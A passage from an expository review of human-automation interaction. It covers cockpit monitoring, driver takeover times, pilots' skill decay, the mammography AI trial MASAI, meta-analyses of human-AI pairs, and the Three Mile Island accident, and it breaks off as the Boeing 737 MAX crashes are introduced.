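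Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot on, the average time the flying pilot spent looking at the attitude display fell from 213 seconds to 48. The monitoring pilot did not make up for this, since that pilot's time on the same display also fell, from 59 seconds to 40. Both pilots looked more at the navigation display.

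Jarvis called this parallel monitoring. If each pilot has a 20% chance of missing something and their misses are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they always look at the same things at the same moments, both can miss it up to 20% of the time. An airline might therefore gain more from giving the pilots different things to watch than from telling both to watch more closely.

### Being in control and watching someone else control

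Wickens and Colin Kessel tested whether controlling a system makes it easier to notice that the system has changed. In experiments published from 1979, volunteers either tracked a target with a control stick or watched an autopilot track it. At unpredictable moments, the system began to respond differently to control movements. Those controlling it detected the changes faster.

The likely reason is that controllers have information monitors lack. Controllers feel how far they have moved the stick and expect a matching response on the display, so they notice the change as soon as the response is different. Kessel and Wickens later found that people who had practised controlling the system were better at detecting changes when they went on to monitor it. This supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators who have only ever monitored the system.

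The advantage applies to faults in what a person is controlling. In Parasuraman's experiments, people doing a joystick task missed gauge faults they could easily have detected otherwise. Having a pilot steer may therefore help the pilot notice steering problems but make fuel problems harder to notice.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had volunteers make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying rules. The automation ranged from none, where the volunteers decided alone, to full, where the program decided everything. When the program failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to make their own decisions and understood the situation less well. Those who had shared the decisions with the program lost less of their understanding.

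Endsley (2000) suggests that people who are out of the loop may have trouble because they lose their skills, stop watching carefully, receive different feedback or process information passively instead of using it. One session is too short to lose a skill through disuse. Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely explanation in their experiment. If they were right, better displays would only partly solve the problem, because people would still need a reason to use what they were shown.

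### Takeovers in automated cars

Driving simulators have produced most of the data on takeover times, probably because drivers are easier to recruit than pilots. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall average was a little under three seconds. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 90 metres in three seconds.

Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations and when a sound or vibration alerted them. They took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing a task that required looking away from the road. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average time was longer.

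The average takeover time can make a warning seem more adequate than it is. Suppose takeover times have a median of 2.5 seconds, and their natural logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average is then about 2.8 seconds. A car that gives seven seconds' warning allows two and a half times the average, but that would still be too short for about one takeover in 50.

Takeover times also depend on how much time people think they have. In a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Presumably many could have done it faster. Times measured in emergencies may be closer to how fast drivers can take over, while times from calm takeovers may be closer to how long they take when they choose the pace.

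Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily drive well. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle. With less warning, drivers reacted sooner but generally drove worse. A driver can grab the wheel before understanding the traffic, much as the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study might have pulled back the levers without knowing the mode. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia found that takeover performance was generally worse when drivers had been doing another task.

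*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, found that automation could make drivers more aware of the road than in manual driving if they used their spare attention to watch the traffic, but made them less aware if they did other tasks. How drivers use that attention matters more when the car also steers, because drivers using cruise control alone still have to attend to the road.

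Findings on partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, are less consistent. This led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to conduct a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies found that drivers' workload was at an unsuitable level, while others found it similar to manual driving. Some also reported that drivers glanced away from the road much more often. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what experimenters allowed drivers to do, since telling people to watch the road removes much of the temptation to look away that they would face in their own cars.

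### Which flying skills fade

The driving experiments are too short to test Bainbridge's prediction that people lose skills they stop using. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) came closer to testing it by studying 16 airline pilots who had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft. The pilots had about 17,800 flying hours on average and flew in a Boeing 747-400 simulator.

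Casner and colleagues distinguished hand-eye skill, which pilots use to read instruments and move controls, from the cognitive skill of keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults. They took the distinction from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Thoroughly learned hand-eye skills lasted well, but cognitive skills deteriorated.

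The 16 airline pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, although only two said they at least sometimes practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. During the arrival, the group strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 15% of cases when flying without either aid, compared with 8% on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few pilots the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of skill.

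The pilots had more trouble with a mixture of manual and automatic control. In the climb after an abandoned landing, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, but 6% when they also controlled the thrust by hand. Errors during the arrival had already led Casner and colleagues to suspect that the autothrottle, or pilots' understanding of it, caused problems when the autopilot was off. Pilots may therefore find it harder to fly with some of the automation off than with all of it off.

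The pilots navigated much worse without the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. They had to rely on older radio beacons, which all had learned to use but none still practised with. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But only one completed the exercise without a scored error. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Four did not set the final approach course, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

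To test how well pilots diagnosed faults, the experimenters secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true altitude, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who did not check the other altimeters, which were working.

The experimenters also blocked the airspeed sensors, which made all the airspeed readings in the cockpit wrong. A similar fault began the events that led to the crash of Air France Flight 447. Fifteen of the pilots followed the wrong readings until the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column, warned that the aircraft was close to a stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so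 13 times.

The pilots knew that something was wrong but often failed to find out what it was or to prevent it from affecting the flight. In the laboratory experiments on watching gauges, the main difficulty was noticing the problem at all. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better, perhaps because they practised only a few familiar failures.

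Bainbridge expected former experts to handle the controls like beginners, but the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study handled them more like rusty experts. The pilots' trouble with navigation and diagnosis does fit her argument that people struggle to recall knowledge they seldom use.

Even that conclusion needs some caution, because Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, or compare them with pilots who had never used it. Some of the errors may have had other causes, since the experimenters chose an airport unfamiliar to most of the pilots and told the copilot not to point out problems, which a real colleague would have done. The 1971 experiment tested its pilots before and after the break, but they had stopped flying altogether during it. Neither experiment shows how fast pilots lose a particular skill while they supervise automation.

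The pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they began supervising automation. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result about hand-eye skills might not apply if airlines reduced that initial training.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. On autopilot, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With a sample of 16, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

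Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their cognitive skills by following the computer's work and lose them by letting their minds wander. Some pilots may also simply be better at concentrating, both while monitoring and while navigating. If attentive monitoring does preserve skill, pilots could practise on every flight without switching off any automation. But Casner and colleagues were unsure whether people can learn to monitor in this way, because it is hard to keep thinking about a system that seldom fails.

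### The dispute over the degree of automation

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* to find out how much automation designers should use. They counted automation as higher in degree if it did more within a stage of work or extended to a later stage. With a higher degree of automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

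The harm was most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. For example, if air traffic software only highlights two aircraft on course to collide, the controller still has to think about where each is going and choose which one should turn. If the software also chooses the turn, the controller can approve it with much less thought. If that software then fails, the controller has to start choosing turns after a day of only approving them.

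Automating decisions can still make sense despite this trade-off. Suppose that automatic selection saves an operator 10 seconds on each routine decision but adds five minutes to the time it takes to handle a failure. It saves time overall if it fails less than once in every 30 decisions. But that saving matters little if the extra five minutes are long enough for a reactor to overheat, so designers have to compare the harm done by delays as well as their length.

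Some researchers doubt that the degree of automation predicts enough to be useful. David Kaber pointed out that individual experiments had produced inconsistent results, and questioned whether models based on the degree of automation help in design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of his concerns.

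Jamieson and Skraaning objected more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts. On this view, researchers can't use experiments on simple tasks to deduce how people will perform in a nuclear control room, so they should study complex work directly and draw design principles from what they find.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning reported on licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room. More automation did not produce the predicted pattern of better routine work and worse performance when the automation failed.

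In the title of their 2020 reply, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues accepted that the experiment had found no effect of the degree of automation, but denied that it was a proper test of what they call the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that a taller tree falls harder. A proper test would need extra automation that gives operators substantial help with their routine work. If it helps them little, they may not come to depend on it, and they then lose little when it fails.

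That is a fair requirement, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If critics find no harm when the automation fails, defenders can answer that it wasn't helpful enough in routine use. To prevent this, both sides could agree before an experiment on how much the automation must improve routine performance for the test to be fair. They would also need enough operators to detect a moderate effect, which is difficult because licensed nuclear crews are scarce.

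The evidence for the trade-off is strongest for individuals doing fairly simple tasks. It is less clear for trained crews, who have colleagues, alarms and written procedures to help them when one system fails. A control-room designer can reasonably treat the trade-off as a risk to check for in a simulator, but can't calculate its size from the 18 experiments.

### When people expect the failure

People in a simulator usually know that something will go wrong. Airlines use simulators to practise emergencies, and a driver who volunteers for an experiment on automated cars can guess that the automation will stop at some point. Even one surprise changes what people do next. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

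Many simulator studies also leave out most of the boredom. Sarter and Woods sped up the simulated aircraft during quiet parts of the flight to save time. That was reasonable for a study of what pilots knew, but it removed the long periods in which a pilot's attention might drift. Their questions also drew the pilots' attention to the automation, so the pilots may have thought about it more than on an ordinary flight.

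Experimenters can make a simulated emergency less predictable, though the pilot still knows that the flight isn't real. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams presented airline pilots with stalls, sudden changes of wind and engine failures. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when these events occurred as they do in standard training, but their responses varied much more and were often less appropriate when the events came unexpectedly. Good results in routine training tests may therefore depend partly on knowing which emergency is coming.

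## Experiments and trials of people and machines as partners

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who shared decisions with an expert system kept more of their understanding than people who left every decision to it. Keeping the operator involved in normal work, as the machine's partner, might therefore avoid some of the problems with monitoring and taking over. But it is easy to call an arrangement a partnership when the person does little more than approve the machine's proposals.

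### What a partnership requires

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, started from how people work together. People in a joint activity agree, usually without saying so, to pursue shared goals and to warn one another before dropping out. They can roughly predict what the others will do and redirect them when conditions change. They also have common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and repair when they notice a misunderstanding.

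Drivers have an agreement of this kind. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital may have good reason to break the rules of the road, but can turn on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the car is no longer predictable. Automation that silently compensates for ice on a wing gives the crew no such warning until it nears its limit. Engineers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold. Klein, Woods and colleagues think these alarms tend to sound too early or too late because the threshold doesn't change with the situation.

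Keeping common ground takes effort. In one Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check, which was an aide's job. He had to do this even though both men had the same information in front of them.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduce the requirements for the machine to two. Users must be able to see what it is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. Engineers can build and test both. A machine that can predict and correct the person in return is harder to build, and one that adapts to its operator's habits may also become less predictable to the operator. In 2004 Klein, Woods and colleagues thought that no automation that existed or was expected soon could fully enter into the agreements people make with each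 other. They imagined that future machines might be teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be.

Bainbridge's argument about unused skills suggests that the person also has to keep practising. Someone who has spent a year agreeing with a machine may still have the authority to correct it but no longer know when to.

### Computer support for the operator's own decisions

Bainbridge ended her 1983 paper by describing ways a computer could help with decisions the operator still made. It could give advice, catch errors, improve the displays or take over some of the work when the operator was busy.

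In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge saw no point in having a computer give instructions to an operator who simply carries them out, since the computer could operate a more reliable device directly. Advice leaves the person more to do, and can cover the causes of a problem, the relative importance of several problems, the possible actions or how to carry them out. But a person following advice reacts more slowly and less smoothly than one who worked out the actions alone, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". For example, a boiler operator who is told every day which valve to open will learn that the advice is usually good, but may not learn much about how the boiler works.

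Bainbridge preferred to catch errors by checking the effects of an operator's actions, unless the actions had to follow a specific order. A device that stops a tank from overflowing lets the operator decide how to fill it. A designer who forces the operator to open valve A before valve B assumes that this is the best method for every occasion. She also suggested that a display might be too easy to read. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better if they have had to think about its meaning, so an operator might learn less about the process from a display that needed no thought.

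The evidence on using automation to relieve workload was mixed. Ephrath and Young found that people did better with manual control when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, but more deeply in emergencies involving the aircraft itself. Bainbridge presumed that the autopilot was dealing with the outside conditions for them. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that in an aircraft emergency it freed the pilots from flying, so they could think about other things.

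The operator also has to know which tasks the computer is doing, or the two will have the same trouble as a human team with unclear responsibilities. People do not necessarily accept help when they most need it. Sinaiko reported that operators let a computer make most of the assignments when there was little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy.

### A poor suggestion during flight planning

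Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how a computer's advice changes an expert's thinking. They asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather, using one of three versions of a planning program. In the first version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes. In the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The third added a suggested route, displayed as soon as the computer detected a problem.

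One of the four cases was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. This was a poor choice because the storms could grow and join, which the computer did not account for because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who could only draw routes chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who received it automatically.

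Nine of the ten pilots who received the suggestion also worked out a route in another direction, compared with five of the ten who drew their own, so the pilots who received it did not accept it blindly. Several of them found the better western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for part of it. They then went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

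This result is weak evidence that the automatic suggestion made matters worse, because there were so few pilots. If the design had no effect, a split at least as uneven as four pilots in one group of ten and one in the other would still occur about 30% of the time. Another case gives stronger evidence that the design influenced the pilots. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took the one it proposed, which passed fairly close to a storm. Of the ten who drew their own routes, two chose that route and six stayed further from the storm.

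Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. Pilots who drew their own routes had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in on the place where the route turned past the storm and saw how little room there was. The other pilots mostly judged a finished route on a map of the whole country, where it looked fine. The researchers had not expected this difference, although they had designed the program and chosen the cases. Automation bias may come from what an adviser's display leads people to look at, as well as from how much they trust the adviser.

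Making people do more of the work does not reliably protect them from bad decisions. In a third case, four of the ten pilots who drew their routes by hand flew south of a storm into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. Three of the pilots in that group hadn't looked at the winds. On the flight to San Antonio, one pilot drew a route around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

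Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer display the best route in each direction, for example one north and one south of a storm. The pilot would then have to compare the routes, and might look at the details that people notice when drawing a route. But the researchers also warned that pilots could fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one.

### When a pair beats its better member

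A person who reviews a machine's decisions improves them only by correcting more wrong answers than they overturn right ones. If a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 50 of its 100 wrong answers but overturns 70 of its right ones, the pair is right in 900 + 50 − 70 = 880 cases. If the person alone would have been right in 800, the pair gets 80 more cases right than the person would alone, but 20 fewer than the machine would.

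A pair beats its machine only if good corrections outnumber bad ones. It must also beat the person working alone to be better than both. If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *w* of its right answers, the pair beats the machine when

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

In the example, the person corrects 50% of the machine's errors and overturns 7.8% of its right answers. The first rate is more than six times the second, but right answers are nine times as common as errors, so the pair is less accurate than the machine alone.

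The same person would help a worse machine. With a machine that is right in 800 cases, the person would correct 100 errors and overturn about 62 right answers, leaving 838 right answers. With a machine that is right in 990 cases, the person would correct five errors but overturn 77 right answers, reducing the number of right answers from 990 to 918. As machines improve, their partners have to be more selective about overruling them to avoid doing harm. The same applies to people who review the work of AI agents.

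The person could improve the result by overruling the machine less often. In the example, they overruled it 120 times. Suppose they instead accepted the machine's answer in the 60 cases where they were least sure, and that 15 of those overrulings would have been good corrections and 45 bad ones. That would leave 35 good corrections and 25 bad ones, and the pair would be right in 910 cases. This works only if people are right more often when they feel sure.

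Counting cases also treats all errors as equally bad. If leaving a wrong answer in place does twice the harm of overturning a right one, the 50 good corrections offset 100 bad ones, and the original pair does less harm despite its lower score. A hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary tests to find one more cancer.

### Averages from many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from more than 100 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than their better member (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average pair at about the 41st percentile of the better member's scores. But the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better, on average, than people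 alone.

Human-AI pairs did better than either member alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when it outperformed people, as one would expect when the person can overrule the AI. Pairs lost performance in tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

The difference may arise because a decision usually has to end in one answer, so the person can only accept or replace the machine's answer. In creative work, the person can often keep the best parts of their own work and the machine's. Someone writing a report, for example, can keep one paragraph of a machine's draft, rewrite the next and delete another.

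Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis predated generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative systems, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs of people and AI again performed better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern isn't limited to one generation of AI. AI alone clearly outperformed people in decision tasks, while the two performed more similarly in creative tasks.

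Pairs tended to do better when the person and the machine divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This held when pairs were compared with people alone and with the better member of the pair. When the AI explained its answers, people gained more from working with it. These associations may have other causes, since experiments that divide the work may also use different tasks or more experienced people.

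Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone. The others can show that people do better with the AI's help, but not that the two together do better than the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis. Vaccaro and her colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and called this a sanity check. The studies also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Because the analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, many of the systems in it are probably older than those now in use.

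Comparing a pair with its better member is also slightly biased against the pair. Suppose a person, a machine and the pair would each score 80% in the long run, but a short experiment measures each score with a standard error of three points. The higher of the person's and the machine's measured scores will average 81.7% by chance, so the pair will seem 1.7 points worse on average even though all three are equally good. This bias is larger in small experiments, and could explain some of the average loss but probably not the large losses seen when the AI is much stronger.

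### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for partnership comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine each woman's X-rays. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with an AI program called Transpara.

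The program gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the case themselves. The program flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists were to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

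Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 women in the standard group (5.0 per 1,000). They recalled 772 women without cancer in the AI group and 765 in the standard group. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. Large programmes without random assignment have reported similar gains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists in a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it.

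Finding more cancers is not necessarily better for patients, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference was not statistically significant. The true rate with AI could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher than the standard rate, which narrowly met the trial's requirement that it be no more than 20% higher.

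Gommers and colleagues also reported that screening with AI had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those plus the interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a difference of only about 11, while the radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening. Even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen, those 76 extra cancers would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

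Some of the other 65 or so may be cancers that standard screening would have found at a later visit, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may never have caused harm, and chance may account for a few. The types of cancer are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The lowest grade of non-invasive cancer did not become more common. But neither analysis reported on deaths from breast cancer.

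MASAI also had no group in which the program worked alone, so it can't show that the pair did better than either member would by itself. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, allows a partial comparison. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, one radiologist and an AI program found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the program alone found 2% fewer. Neither did significantly worse than two radiologists. The pair seems to have found slightly more cancers than the program alone, but these figures don't include false alarms, and reducing those is a large part of why a radiologist is there.

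### Why this division of work may have succeeded

In the MASAI trial, both the program and a radiologist examined nearly every image in the AI group, rather than dividing the work as the Fitts list would. The program's score determined which women got a second radiologist, so the program saved work mainly by selecting the images for second reading. The first radiologist still had to read images with low scores.

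Sorting the images also changes how common cancer is in each pile. Suppose 1,000 examinations include six cancers, five of which are among the 100 examinations with the highest scores. A radiologist reading those 100 will see cancer in one examination in 20, compared with one in 167 overall. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, people missed fewer targets when targets were more common. But the other 900 examinations would include only one cancer, and the single radiologist reading them would know that the program had rated them as safer. Sorting may therefore make it harder to find the cancers the program missed.

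Hiding the marks until the end let radiologists form their own opinion first. This should have protected them from the problem seen in Layton and colleagues' study, where a suggestion shown to pilots at the start influenced everything that followed. But radiologists could see the risk score from the beginning, so the protection was incomplete. For the riskiest 1% of images, the instruction to recall the patient unless the alarm was obviously false made it harder for radiologists to overrule the program when it was right.

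The trial doesn't show which of these features mattered, because the researchers introduced them all together. They could find out by adding a group in which the program sorts the images but marks nothing, or one in which the marks are visible from the start.

The trial also kept the radiologists in practice. Only 16 took part, and before each session they rolled a die to decide whether to read images with or without AI, so on average half of their sessions were entirely unaided. This resembled the spell of manual control that Bainbridge wanted in every shift. If a hospital uses AI for every patient, radiologists lose this unaided practice and also read fewer images in total. Most of the radiologists in the trial had also learned their skills without AI, since all but two had more than five years' experience of screening. The results may therefore not apply to radiologists who train with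 the program from their first day.

### Whether "partner" describes a real role

By the standards of Klein, Woods and colleagues, the Swedish radiologists did not have a partner. They could overrule the program's score but could not ask what it was based on, and the score did not take the radiologist's opinion into account. The radiologists and the program also had no agreement of the kind people make with each other. A sceptic would say that the radiologists used a good sorting device, and that calling it a partner only adds the impression that it shares responsibility for missed cancers.

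The radiologist was a partner in the looser sense of a person who shares decisions with a machine during normal work. The radiologist examined the images and made the decision every time, whereas a backup would have stepped in only when the program failed. This difference affects the person's attention, practice and knowledge of the case, so the role matters even though the machine isn't a colleague.

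Generative AI has made the stricter meaning more plausible than it was in 2004. A person can now redirect a machine in ordinary language, ask what it intends to do and negotiate the goal. But in the 2026 analysis, which includes machines of this kind, pairs still did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Conversation may make a machine easier to direct, but it may not help the person judge when to do so.

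These averages could also underestimate the person's value, because most experiments measure performance on ordinary cases. In the earlier example, the pair gave 20 fewer right answers in 1,000 than the machine alone. Suppose something goes wrong with the machine on some days and it gets only 500 cases right. If the person corrects and overturns its answers at the same rates as before, the pair will get about 711 right. Losing 20 right answers on each normal day is worth accepting if at least one day in 11 is bad, or if an undetected bad day would be disastrous.

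This defence depends on the person still correcting the machine at the usual rate when something goes wrong. After months of seeing the machine succeed, the person may check it less carefully, and would then have changed from a partner into a monitor even though the job description stayed the same. A hospital or airline could test for this by measuring the performance of the machine alone, the person alone and the pair when they start working together, and again a year later with some of the machine's answers deliberately made wrong.

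## Accident investigations

Accident investigators study operators who were doing their real jobs and, unlike volunteers in a simulator, had no particular reason to expect trouble. But investigators can't rerun an accident with one condition changed, so any account of its causes rests partly on argument.

### Three Mile Island

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *The Need For Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, gives an almost minute-by-minute account of what happened next.

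The reactor heated water that circulated under high pressure, which kept it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, about half full of water with steam above it, controlled the pressure. When the pumps stopped, the reactor's water grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the tank opened as designed to let some out. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

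A lamp in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. But the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

The operators had no gauge for the amount of water in the reactor, so they judged it by the level in the pressurizer. This works as long as the reactor's water stays liquid and any leak is outside the pressurizer. They had also learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, which they called "going solid", because without a cushion of steam the pressure is hard to control and can damage the system.

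Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The level in the tank was already rising, partly because the reactor's water was heating up and expanding. The operators took the rising level to mean there was too much water. Between two and three minutes later, one of them, Edward Frederick, shut down one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He told the commission that he had thought the system would soon go solid.

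The pressure had fallen so far that the water in the reactor began to boil. The steam took up space and pushed water into the tank, so the level rose again. Relying on their mental model, the operators reached a wrong conclusion that each new reading seemed to confirm, and they even began draining water from the system.

About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps could have supplied three times that rate at full flow, but after Frederick's change they supplied less than a third of the leak rate. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps at full flow.

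Other readings pointed to a leak, but each was easy to explain away. Falling pressure at a constant temperature should have been a clear sign, but the panel displayed the two numbers without indicating that together they meant boiling. One procedure gave a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve as evidence that the valve was open. The pipe had been close to 200°F for some time because of a small leak, so the shift supervisor attributed the high reading to leftover heat. Recorded data show that the pipe reached 285°F. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms went off, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind.

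At 5:14 and 5:41 the operators turned off the main coolant pumps, which were shaking violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. This followed their training and protected the pumps, but it stopped the forced flow of water through the core. Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22, though witnesses disagreed about who was responsible. By one account, a question from the reactor supplier's representative during a telephone call led to the closure, and by another, a supervisor arriving for the next shift was responsible. Frederick also testified that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. If either of the first two accounts is right, the valve was closed because of someone who had not spent the previous two hours relying on the wrong explanation.

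By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water. The operators restored a strong flow at 8:26, and the core was probably covered again by about 10:30. The plant suffered enormous damage, but the commission found that most of the radiation stayed inside and that the main effect on people's health was mental stress.

The design of the Three Mile Island plant made its operators the backup for slow accidents. Engineers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe in great detail and automated the response because nobody could react in time. They had paid much less attention to small leaks, which leave people time to act. The operators had far longer than the several minutes Bainbridge wanted people to have for working out an unfamiliar fault, but the time didn't help much while they were reasoning from the wrong mental model.

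An earlier incident makes it hard to blame this crew. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor also came from Babcock & Wilcox. The tank's level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. Different people made the same mistake in the same situation, which is roughly what the theory of human-task mismatch predicts. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. A senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memorandum that the same mistake at another time could cause a very serious accident, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it had sent none when the accident happened thirteen months later.

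Other investigators had already concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause of the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission agreed that the operators' actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident. But it also held the utility, its suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on the lessons of earlier incidents. It thought these problems made such an accident eventually inevitable. One commissioner, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, added that the utility was mainly responsible. No court convicted an operator. In 1984 the utility pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, but the charge concerned its leak tests before the accident.

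### The Boeing 737 MAX and Air France 447

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the sea less than 12 minutes later, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in each case a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

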